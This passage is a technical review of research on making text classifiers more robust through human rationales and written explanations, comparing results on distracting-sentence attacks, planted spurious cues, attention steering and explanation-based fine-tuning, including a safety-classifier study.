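For each dataset, Chen and colleagues fixed in advance the share of the text that the model selects, from 10% of the words in beer reviews to 70% of the sentences in question answering. The model selects the same share at test time, so it can't respond to a distracting sentence by selecting less.

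### Inserted sentences

Chen and colleagues used five datasets. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question. The other two datasets contain beer reviews and hotel reviews, which the model classifies by what they say about the beer's appearance or the hotel's cleanliness.

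They inserted one sentence at the start or end of each test text that did not change the right answer. None of the models had been trained on such insertions. A string of random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The more damaging insertions resembled the claim or question, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married."

The table gives scores before and after this stronger attack, averaged over the two positions. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

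| Dataset | Full-text model | Select-then-predict | Select-then-predict, trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude, from how much scores drop under attack, that select-then-predict models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets. The scores under attack are less favourable to these models. One select-then-predict model scored higher than the full-text model under attack on three of those four datasets, but its lead on MultiRC was only 0.6 points. On the fourth, SQuAD, its score dropped less but was still lower under attack. A second select-then-predict model, SPECTRA, did better than the full-text model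 under attack only on Beer and, by 0.3 points, on MultiRC.

The gains on FEVER and Beer hold by either measure. On FEVER, the select-then-predict model scores 2.9 points below the full-text model without the attack and 4.7 points above it under attack. On Beer, the attack lowers the full-text model's accuracy to 59.5%, below the 68.9% it would get by always giving the more common label, while the select-then-predict model still scores 88.0%.

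This result is reversed on Hotel. The select-then-predict model falls to 59.3%, 20 points below the full-text model, and SPECTRA falls to 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, adding the sentence "My car is very filthy" to the start of a favourable review changed the answer to negative.

Training on marked evidence did not help the models against the attack. Chen and colleagues tried it on three datasets, and for SQuAD, which has no human rationales, they treated the sentence containing the answer as the evidence. The attacked scores hardly moved, falling by 1.2 points on FEVER, rising by 0.1 on MultiRC and staying the same on SQuAD. The clean scores rose by 2.4, 3.3 and 9.4 points respectively. They correctly report that the drop from clean to attacked scores grew on all three datasets, but it grew because the clean scores rose, so it is a stretch to call it a loss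 of robustness.

### Why the distraction gets through

To find out how distractions reach the predictor, Chen and colleagues checked what the selector chose on FEVER when the distracting sentence was inserted at the start. The model without human rationales answered 91.1% of items correctly when it selected the real evidence and left out the distraction, compared with 73.6% when it selected the distraction and left out the real evidence.

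The selector chose the distraction in 56% of items, compared with the roughly 40% expected by chance, since it selects about 40% of the sentences in a passage. The model trained on human rationales chose the distraction in 88% of items, but it also found the real evidence more often, in 88% of items compared with 66%. That probably explains why its score under attack was at most about a point lower.

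The Hotel result has a similar cause. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences of the form "My car is ..." and recorded how often the selector picked the adjective. It picked "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, but "old" or "new" only 50%. The selector had learned to find words about cleanliness, so it picked them even in a sentence about a car. The beer model picked "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

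Relevant adjectives don't always do this much damage. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence about an ugly or beautiful carpet into the beer reviews, which the models judge for appearance, the select-then-predict model still scored 83.1%, compared with 61.6% for the full-text model. The position of the distraction also matters. On SQuAD, a distraction at the start of the passage lowered the select-then-predict model's score from 77.1 to 40.9, while one at the end lowered it only to 72.1. Averaging the two results hides how badly the model does when the distraction comes first, a weakness an attacker could easily exploit.

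### Training a model to ignore text

Chen and colleagues propose training the selector to reject irrelevant text. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, the model without human rationales then selected the distraction in 9% of items instead of 56%. Its score under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, only 0.6 points below its clean score. The model with human rationales improved from 81.4% to 86.1% under attack. The gains on MultiRC were about 2 points. Training with sentences unrelated to the claims thus taught the models to ignore distractions tailored to them.

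Chen and colleagues gave the same training to a model that marks evidence as a side task but answers from the full text. Its score on attacked FEVER examples rose by only 1.6 points, to 78.7%. Both types of model were trained to reject the extra sentences, but only in the select-then-predict model does rejecting a sentence hide it from the predictor. This is good evidence that the mask itself contributes to robustness.

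In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) went further and trained models on the attack itself. Their attack replaces the names and numbers in a claim with similar ones and swaps other words for their opposites, so that "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" becomes "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." They added an attacked copy of every training example and compared several ways of using these copies. The clean and attacked accuracies for BERT were:

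| Training | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no attacked examples | 88.2 → 78.9 | 68.6 → 62.6 |
| Full text, attacked examples added | 88.5 → 84.8 | 67.3 → 61.6 |
| Selector trained on human rationales, no attacked examples | 88.0 → 76.7 | 70.0 → 64.4 |
| Selector trained to drop only the attack words | 87.1 → 87.7 | 69.6 → 66.2 |
| Selector trained on human rationales, attacked examples added | 87.5 → 87.5 | 70.5 → 69.4 |

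Training the selector to drop the attack words beat adding attacked examples to the training data in all six comparisons (three datasets, each with BERT and the similar model RoBERTa), by an average of 2.4 points. Adding ten attacked copies of each example instead of one still did worse than training the selector.

Human rationales alone gave no reliable protection. Selectors trained on them picked 60% to 92% of the attack words but only 8% to 18% of the other words. The paper's explanation is convincing. People mark the part of a passage that bears on the question, so a selector trained on their rationales learns to find text that resembles the question. The attack sentence imitates the question, so the selector finds it too. This probably also explains why human rationales led Chen and colleagues' selector to pick the distraction more often.

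When the training data already included attacked examples, human rationales made no real difference on FEVER. On MultiRC, they raised the attacked score by 3.2 points for BERT and lowered it by 2.6 for RoBERTa. One error shows how human rationales can hurt. A story says that all five of Susan's friends came to her party and that she sent each a thank-you card, and the question is whether she sent five cards. The selector trained on human rationales left out the attack sentence but also the number of friends, and the predictor answered "false".

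The selector trained only to drop attack words didn't make this mistake, because it kept more than 95% of the original text on these two datasets. That makes it a good filter but a nearly useless explanation, since a reader shown 95% of a passage learns almost nothing about the reason for the answer. The selectors trained on human rationales and attacked examples kept only 14% to 24% of the text.

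All of these figures are for an attack that the developers knew about in advance, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues state. Their SQuAD results suggest some tolerance for variation, since models trained on automatically generated attacks still coped with versions that people had rewritten. An attack that altered the evidence itself would need a different defence.

### Steering attention with human highlights

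Attention steering leaves the predictor's input alone. BERT computes attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and a special token gathers information from the whole text for the final classification. Developers can train the weights of this token to resemble a target based on human highlights. If someone has highlighted "hate" in "I hate this movie", the target might give "hate" a weight of 0.48 and each of the other three words 0.17. The training loss is then

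*L* = *L*(classification) + λ · *L*(attention)

where the second term measures the distance between the model's weights and the target, and λ determines how much this distance counts.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied this method to e-SNLI. They marked a word as relevant if an annotator had highlighted it or, in another version, used it in a written explanation. The model needs these marks only during training. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), their models improved on both the original dataset and inference data from other sources. The same review describes the wider results as mixed. One group gained between 0.4% and 3% in accuracy on three tasks, and another found that guidance from rationales did not necessarily help on text from a new domain.

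The usual explanation for gains like these is that the highlights teach the model to rely on the same words people do. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested this with a control that earlier work had lacked. For each training text, they randomly picked as many words as people had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible, and steered the model's attention towards the random words instead. They trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, to detect sentiment, hate speech and the position a text takes on a topic.

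Steering helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training texts, and random words often helped about as much as human highlights, including on text from other sources. A model seems unlikely to learn the right evidence by being steered toward random words, so the result fits the idea that rationales mainly act as regularization.

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this idea by shuffling the labels, so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorizing. Unsteered BERT began to memorize after about 100 training steps, but steered models did not, whether the target was human-made or random.

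They also checked whether steering changed which words the models relied on, using SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Models whose attention matched the human highlights more closely did not have SHAP scores that matched them more closely. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, similarly found a meaningful effect on such scores only when training forced the explanation loss to a low level. Either steering barely changes how the model decides, or methods like SHAP miss the change.

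### Planted punctuation

Human highlights did better than random words in one experiment with strong spurious cues. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in the altered positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in the altered negative ones. A model could then classify the altered reviews by punctuation alone.

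They tested the models on reviews with the same cue, reviews with the cue reversed and unaltered reviews. A model that relies on punctuation should do very well on the first set and fail on the second. Unsteered BERT did, with an F1 score of 1.00 on the first and 0.07 or less on the second. The table gives BERT's scores on the reversed and unaltered reviews, for the version of steering that penalizes squared differences in attention.

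| Altered training reviews | Test reviews | No steering | Random words | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | cue reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | unaltered | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 50% | unaltered | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 75% | unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

With 75% of the reviews altered, human highlights raised the score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random highlights barely changed it. The random selection never included exclamation or question marks, so drawing attention away from punctuation can't explain the difference, and the content of the highlights clearly mattered here.

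But the same model scored 0.01 when the cue was reversed, so it still followed the planted punctuation almost every time it was present. The model had also learned to judge sentiment from the words, which it used when the cue was missing. That is useful, but much less so than learning to rely on the words instead of the cue.

DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation to begin with, and steering could help it more. With 75% of the reviews altered and a penalty on absolute differences, its score on reversed cues was 0.05 without steering, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human highlights. With the squared penalty, however, human highlights and random words gave identical scores. These are averages over three training runs, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on the penalty and on λ. The experiment supports only the claim that human highlights can reduce dependence on a strong spurious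 cue if developers choose the method well.

### Stable answers with unstable explanations

Robustness training might also improve explanations. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) used adversarially altered examples to train a model to classify a text and mark the evidence for its answer. The classifier processes the full text, so it can use words outside the marked evidence.

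Adversarial training improved both the model's answers and its rationales. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 94.0%, and the overlap between the model's rationales and human ones (token F1) rose from 47.7 to 50.6. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.7% and overlap from 54.7 to 57.3. The full model was also more resistant than ordinary BERT to attacks that replace words throughout a review. Under one such attack, it got 38% of reviews right, compared with 3% for ordinary BERT. The attack tests used only 100 reviews, and they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the full model differed from ordinary BERT in several other ways. Even so, robustness and the plausibility of the rationales clearly improved together.

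Li and colleagues measured the rationales on unattacked text. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attack could change a model's rationale without changing its answer. With full access to a select-then-predict model, they searched automatically for meaningless words that would have this effect when added to a text. They ran 200 tests on five models and five datasets, and counted only the items whose answer stayed the same.

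All five models were vulnerable to the attack. They tended to select the inserted words or other meaningless text, and to drop words that people had marked as evidence. In beer reviews, one model shifted towards commas, full stops and similar tokens in 57.0% of the affected items. Another selected text unrelated to the beer's appearance in 48.1%. These answers were as accurate as before, but the reasons given for them made no sense.

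A select-then-predict model can give a right answer with a nonsensical rationale because its selector and predictor train together. The selection may still contain some of the real evidence, but the predictor may also have learned to use signals that mean nothing to people. For example, if the selector picked commas in favourable reviews and full stops in unfavourable ones, the predictor could learn to answer perfectly from the punctuation. The rationale would then be exactly what the predictor used but useless as an explanation.

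Training on human rationales did not prevent these shifts, and neither did replacing an older text encoder with BERT. Zhang, Kong and colleagues also trained a model on adversarial examples taken from Li and colleagues' work, and this training should make its answers more robust. Its explanations did not become significantly more robust, and in one version they became less so. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with stable answers also has stable explanations. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who used a different model and measured agreement with people on ordinary text.

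### A frontier of accuracy and plausibility

None of these experiments maps the best combinations of performance and explanation that a set of models can reach. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, did this for accuracy and plausibility. They trained classifiers on a weighted sum of two losses:

*L* = *w*₁ · *L*(classification) + *w*₂ · *L*(rationale), with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

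The second loss falls when the model gives the correct label a higher score for the human rationale than for random words from the same text. An optimization program chose the weights to produce models that covered the range of possible compromises. Resck and colleagues then explained each model's answers with LIME, which tracks how the prediction changes when words are removed. They measured how well LIME ranked the human-marked words above the rest.

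Resck and colleagues trained 30 versions of DistilBERT, a compact form of BERT, to detect hate speech. The most plausible one gained 1.1 points of plausibility over ordinary training and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simpler model based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. But when they picked one model for each of nine combinations of model type and dataset, five of the nine beat ordinary training on both measures. They picked these models by eye from their test results, which probably makes the models look better than they are, and most of the improvements were under one point.

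Resck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is a trade-off in the classic sense, because in all but one case no model was best on both measures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise alone would usually produce the same result. If 30 equally good models differed only by chance, independently on each measure, one model would come first on both only one time in 30, and on average about four models would be on the frontier. They found better evidence of a conflict in some cases, where accuracy fell steadily as the rationale loss was given more weight.

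Even that conflict holds only for the models they trained. They adjusted only the final layer of the language models, so the rest of the network could not adapt to the rationales. They also say the trade-off arises once the architecture is fixed. A model with more freedom to adapt might score best on both measures.

Their frontier also leaves out robustness. The FEVER results for BERT from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give two points on a frontier that compares accuracy under attack with brevity of explanation. The selector that kept nearly all of the original text reached 87.7% under attack, and the one that followed human rationales and kept about a quarter of the text reached 87.5%. Producing a usable explanation therefore lowered accuracy under attack by 0.2 points. On MultiRC, the same change made one model more robust and the other less, so there is no sign in these experiments that a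 short rationale reduces robustness by a fixed amount.

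## Experiments with written explanations

Two groups tested whether training models on written explanations instead of highlights reduces their reliance on spurious cues. Ross and colleagues warned that such training can make models less robust, but Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reported large robustness gains in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*.

### Test items on which the cues mislead

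Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models, using two sizes each, with 140 to 774 million parameters, of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are language models from 2019 and 2020. One task was natural language inference, with 1,000 to 100,000 training pairs and human explanations from e-SNLI. The other was commonsense question answering, with 1,000 to 7,598 training questions and human explanations from ECQA. For each model and amount of data, they compared training on answers alone with training on answers followed by explanations. They repeated each comparison with 5 random starting points for natural language inference and 10 for question answering.

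They measured robustness for inference with four sets of items:

- HANS is McCoy and colleagues' test of whether a model relies on word overlap.
- CAD contains pairs that people edited so that the correct label changed. A model that relies on a word the edit left in place will tend to repeat its old answer.
- The hypothesis-only subset contains ordinary test items that a classifier gets wrong when it receives the hypothesis without the premise.
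- The "hard" subset contains ordinary test items on which the spurious cues in the training data point to a wrong label.

To build the hard subset, the researchers looked for features that appeared with one label more often than chance would explain (a z-score above 2). They found 3,496 in the inference data. High word overlap appeared with entailment, for example, and the words "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" with contradiction. They counted a test item as easy if its features pointed to the right label and hard if they pointed to a wrong one, and they excluded items with features of both kinds. This left 76 easy items and 333 hard ones. The question-answering data had only 43 such features, all with much weaker links to the answers, and gave 82 easy and 372 hard items.

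The hard subset comes from the same source as the training data, so a model can't fail on it just because the style of text is new. But it has only 333 items. For a model with 74% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of items is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 333), or 2.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same items is more precise. If exactly one of them is right on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10 / 333), or 1.7 points. The standard errors that Ross and colleagues report cover variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

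### Help with little data, harm with more

For inference, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data were scarce. With more data, explanations lowered these models' accuracy on the hard and hypothesis-only subsets and widened the gap between easy and hard items, except in BART-large. BART-base also did worse on HANS. Explanations lowered the T5 models' HANS scores at every training set size, but they narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard items with 5,000 or more training examples.

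Larger models generally gained more from explanations, or lost less, than smaller models of the same family, but size made no noticeable difference when all six models were compared together.

The question-answering results were less clear. Explanations generally helped BART-large and GPT-2-large, but the other models tended to become less robust with the full 7,598 questions. Most improvements on the hard subset were about as large as their standard errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations might matter more when the training data contain more spurious cues, which would explain the clearer effects for inference.

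The claim that explainability "can" reduce robustness is therefore well supported. The paper's abstract also makes a stronger claim, that training on explanations "tends to hurt robustness" when data are plentiful. This fits the results for BART-base and the GPT-2 models on inference fairly well, but it fits the other results less well.

### What the explanations contribute

To test whether explanations help only by regularizing the model, Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that each training pair came with an explanation of a different pair. The table shows the results for BART-large with 1,000 inference pairs. It gives the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone and the change from that accuracy for the other two models.

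| Test | Answers only | True explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.62 | +1.05 ± 0.21 | −0.59 ± 0.37 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | −2.11 ± 0.45 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +0.86 ± 0.52 |
| Hypothesis-only subset | 73.68 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | −1.81 ± 0.50 |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
| Easy minus hard | 14.70 | −2.04 ± 1.93 | +4.15 ± 2.85 |

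The gain of 2.04 points on the hard subset is about seven items out of 333, which would be weak evidence alone. Gains on CAD and the hypothesis-only subset were similar in size, so a small benefit is plausible. On HANS, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap scores 50%, and BART-large scored 50.18%. True explanations raised this by less than half a point, so they did almost nothing to reduce the model's reliance on word overlap at this amount of data.

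Accuracy on easy items, calculated by adding the easy-minus-hard gap to the hard score, was 88.5% both with and without true explanations, so of these two subsets, only the hard items improved. With shuffled explanations, accuracy was 90.2% on easy items and 71.3% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model relied more on the cues. But there were 76 easy items, so the 1.7-point difference on them amounts to little more than one item.

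Shuffled explanations also lowered BART-base's hard score by 4.4 points and T5-large's by 2.6, but left GPT-2-medium's unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that any extra text helps. It also differs from the attention experiments, where random highlights often helped about as much as human ones. However, the shuffled explanations may have been misleading, not just uninformative. Ross and colleagues don't mention swapping explanations only between examples with the same label, and without that restriction many explanations would have supported a different label from the one they were paired with.

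They also compared kinds of true explanation. In one example, the question is where you would get a dog if you don't have one, and the answer is a pet store. The positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation covers why the other options are wrong, for instance that dogs found in a park are street dogs and that a rug is a floor covering. ECQA also has explanations that combine both. With 1,000 questions, BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard subset without explanations. Positive explanations raised this score by 2.2 points, while negative ones lowered it by 3.7 and combined ones by 1.7.

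Ross and colleagues attribute these differences to content rather than length, because negative and combined explanations still did harm after being cut to at most 96 tokens. This control is weak because the limit probably left most negative explanations unchanged. They average 60 tokens, compared with 29 for positive ones. The ranking also does not hold for all models. GPT-2-medium gained 0.9 points from positive explanations, 0.8 from negative ones and 2.1 from combined ones. The experiment shows that the choice of explanation matters but does not establish why.

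### A cue that fits every training example

Ludan and colleagues built training sets in which a cue they had chosen predicted the label. In one experiment, they reduced the e-SNLI labels to "entailment" and "not entailment", then selected 500 entailment pairs longer than the median and 500 non-entailment pairs shorter than it. A model could label all 1,000 training examples correctly by length alone. Length was only weakly related to the label in the 500 test pairs, so a model that relied on it would score about 50%.

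They repeated this with three more cues: whether the first verb was in the present tense, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two clusters a program put the text in when it grouped texts by similarity. Their main model was the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. They trained it either on answers alone or on a human explanation followed by the answer. The table gives accuracy on e-SNLI and CREAK, a set of factual claims to label true or false.

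| Planted cue | e-SNLI, answers only | e-SNLI, explanations | CREAK, answers only | CREAK, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| Sentence length | 69.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 80.2 |
| Present tense | 76.0 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Text cluster | 70.6 | 89.2 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Plural noun | 69.0 | 85.4 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| Average with a cue | 71.4 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 79.1 |

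Without a planted cue, explanations cost 2.4 points on e-SNLI. With a cue, the model trained on answers alone lost about 20 points and the model trained on explanations lost about 5, which left the latter 13 points ahead. Explanations therefore made GPT-3 more robust both by the drop and by the score under the cue. On CREAK they cost nothing without a cue and gained 10 points with one. (The running text of the paper gives a drop of 3.8 points for CREAK with explanations, but the accuracies in its table imply 6.0.)

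A likely reason for the gain is that explanations can teach a model to prefer meaning to length when both fit every training example, which labels can't do. An explanation might say that children who are smiling at a camera must be present, which is impossible to tell from the length of a pair. GPT-3 also wrote its explanation before its answer, so it could use the explanation to choose the answer.

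The gains were much smaller on the two other tasks. In ComVE, the model chooses which of two sentences makes more sense. GPT-3 hardly picked up the cues on this task, and average accuracy with a cue was 91.9% without explanations and 91.7% with them. In SBIC, the model identifies offensive social media posts, and explanations raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. Ludan and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a model would otherwise rely heavily on the cue.

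Explanations don't always help when a model relies heavily on a cue, though. In another SBIC experiment, the cue was the "@" sign of a username, which appeared in every offensive training post and no inoffensive one. The paper's opening figure presents this cue as an example of explanations protecting the model, but in the results, accuracy was 42.6% without explanations and 38.3% with them. The correlation between the model's answers and the "@" sign fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.92. Sentence length was nearly as damaging a cue on SBIC, with 50.4% accuracy without explanations and 53.4% with them.

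The wording of the SBIC explanations may be the cause. The explanation for an inoffensive post can be as simple as "this post does not imply anything offensive", and a model can choose that sentence by checking for an "@" sign as easily as it can choose the label. By contrast, in a similar experiment on e-SNLI, where the cue was words for women and girls, explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. If this account is right, an explanation protects against a cue only when the cue doesn't make the explanation easy to write. Hase and Bansal describe the same weakness when they note that the form of an explanation can give away the label.

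Ludan and colleagues also tested irrelevant explanations, swapping them only between examples with the same label. Across CREAK and e-SNLI, these gained about 3 points over answers alone, while the right explanations gained about 10. Ross and colleagues' shuffled explanations mostly did harm. The results may differ because an irrelevant explanation does little damage if it fits the label and more if it supports another label, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

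A language model can also write the explanations. GPT-3 wrote them for the rest of the training set after being given the correct labels and ten human explanations. Training on these improved performance by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

All of these results are somewhat uncertain because Ludan and colleagues don't report how much they vary between training runs. They give results for the cluster cue on e-SNLI twice. Explanations raise accuracy from 70.6% to 89.2% in one place and from 61.4% to 79.8% in the other. The accuracies differ by about 9 points between the two places, but the advantage of explanations is about 18 points in both.

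### Small models that fail with or without the cue

Smaller models benefited less. Averaged over all tasks and cues, explanations raised the largest GPT-3's score by 6.9 points and the smallest's, with 2.7 billion parameters, by 1.8. Without a cue, they lowered the largest model's score by less than 2 points and the smallest's by 13. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 95% of the largest model's gain, so the method doesn't require an enormous model.

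BART-base and T5-base did far worse, and for them training on explanations first was a failure. Without a cue, explanations lowered BART-base's accuracy on e-SNLI from 85.6% to 46.2%. With a cue, its average accuracy was 55.0% without explanations and 44.1% with them. Ludan and colleagues say the method still generally works for these models, because they define robustness by the drop in accuracy and the correlation between answers and cue. The drop did shrink, from 30.6 points to 2.1, but a model that gets fewer than half of the answers right on a two-way choice has little accuracy left to lose.

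### How far the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order | answer, then explanation | explanation, then answer |
| Parameters | 140 to 774 million | 110 million to 175 billion |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000, sometimes 4,000 |
| Spurious cues | many, already in the data | one, planted, usually perfect |

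Both studies found that explanations can improve robustness when models are trained on 1,000 examples. Ross and colleagues found harm mostly with larger training sets, and Ludan and colleagues never used more than 4,000 examples, so the findings conflict less than the studies' main conclusions suggest.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because extra data had the opposite effect on planted cues. Ludan and colleagues varied both the amount of data and the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI, where a correlation of 1.0 means that the cue fits every training label. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy after training on answers alone, and the number of points that explanations added or took away:

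| Correlation of cue and label | Answers only, 1,000 examples | Answers only, 4,000 examples | Change with explanations, 1,000 examples | Change with explanations, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4 | 94.4 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | 90.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | 88.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | +5.8 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 | +18.4 | +28.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the cue was weak and raised it when the cue was strong. With a perfect cue, their advantage grew from 18 to 29 points as the data increased. The model trained on answers alone improved with more data at every cue strength except 1.0, where it got slightly worse.

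A plausible reason is that more data normally includes more examples in which the cue is wrong, and these teach a model not to rely on it. A perfect cue has no such examples, so more data only strengthens the model's reliance on it. The cues that Ross and colleagues studied do have counterexamples. With 100,000 pairs, a model may learn from labels alone what it would have needed explanations to learn from 1,000, leaving only the drawbacks of learning to explain. This would reconcile the two results, but it's a conjecture. The comparison between 1,000 and 4,000 examples is also confounded, because Ludan and colleagues trained on the larger set for one pass at a higher learning rate and on the smaller set for four passes.

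The order probably matters too. Both studies trained BART-base on 1,000 e-SNLI examples without planting a cue. Explanations changed ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points when the answer came first, but lowered it by 39 points when the explanation came first. This fits the theoretical expectation that a bad explanation can spoil an answer only if the explanation comes first. But the training also differed in other ways. Ross and colleagues also included a copy of each example without its explanation, tuned the learning rate and trained for up to 50 passes.

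Neither study varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. It's unknown whether a model as large as GPT-3 would resist a planted cue if it answered first, whether it would lose robustness after training on 100,000 ordinary examples with explanations, or how putting explanations first would affect results on the hard subsets. To find out, an experiment would have to test both orders with each kind of cue, at several amounts of data, using the same model.

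*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) comes close to part of this design. It describes training on two copies of each question about an image, one with the explanation before the answer and one with the same explanation after it. Because one model learns from both copies, the comparison can isolate the effect of the order in which the model writes its explanation and answer, but not the effect of the order it saw in training.

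### Explanations in the prompt

Explanations can also go into the prompt as part of a few worked examples, without changing the model's parameters. Ludan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 models that they had already trained on e-SNLI answers with a planted cue. The prompt contained ten examples in which the cue did not predict the label. Examples with only answers raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8%. Examples that also included explanations raised it only to 74.4%, even though explanations had helped greatly in training.

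Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested more recent models on ordinary accuracy, not on spurious cues. They gave GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model six examples each, with explanations written by people, the model itself or another model. Human explanations made little difference on the two datasets that had them. Average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 72.6% on e-SNLI and fell from 79.1% to 77.3% on ECQA.

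Explanations written by another model, o3-mini, did much better on some other tasks. They raised accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4% on recognizing sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% on evaluating logical expressions. However, the models given these explanations were also told to write their own. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples already gave 75.2% and 80.6% accuracy on these tasks, so much of the gain may come from the models' own explanations rather than o3-mini's.

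The content of the explanations had some effect. When Dhaini and colleagues swapped human explanations between examples, accuracy on e-SNLI was 10.6 points lower than with matching explanations, but accuracy on ECQA did not fall.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent experiment to Ross and colleagues' is in a company preprint on detecting unsafe requests to chatbots. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 400 million parameters on about 29,000 requests that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Some versions learned to output only the verdict, and others learned to add a one-sentence reason after it. Based on the 2022 results, one would expect adding reasons to do harm here, because the model is small, the data is plentiful and the answer comes first.

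Instead, the reasons helped. Alderete and colleagues trained the model both by adjusting all its parameters and by LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. Scores on the ordinary test set rose by 4.0 points with LoRA and by 1.3 with full training, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The gains were larger on requests from other sources:

| Test | LoRA, verdict only | LoRA, with reason | Full training, verdict only | Full training, with reason |
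|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, accuracy | 55.7 | 69.0 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| ToxicChat, accuracy | 76.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 86.3 |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests flagged | 66.0 | 29.1 | 45.7 | 34.2 |
| OR-Bench, toxic requests flagged | 81.8 | 88.4 | 73.9 | 93.0 |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe requests, so guessing gives 50%. The harmless OR-Bench requests come closest to testing for spurious cues, because they look harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. With reasons, the model flagged fewer of these requests and more of the toxic ones, so it hadn't simply become more lenient.

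In the LoRA version, an irrelevant sentence of the same length did not produce the gain, so the extra text alone can't explain it. But the reasons came from a model with 8 billion parameters, which on its own scored 77.7% on WildJailbreak and flagged under 3% of the harmless requests. The smaller model may have benefited from the larger one's knowledge rather than from explanations as such. The versions without reasons were also weak baselines, since a closely matched model of a different design scored 69.6% on WildJailbreak after training on labels alone. Alderete and colleagues give good evidence that a small model trained on plenty of data need not lose robustness when it learns to explain, but they don't establish why their result differs from the earlier one.

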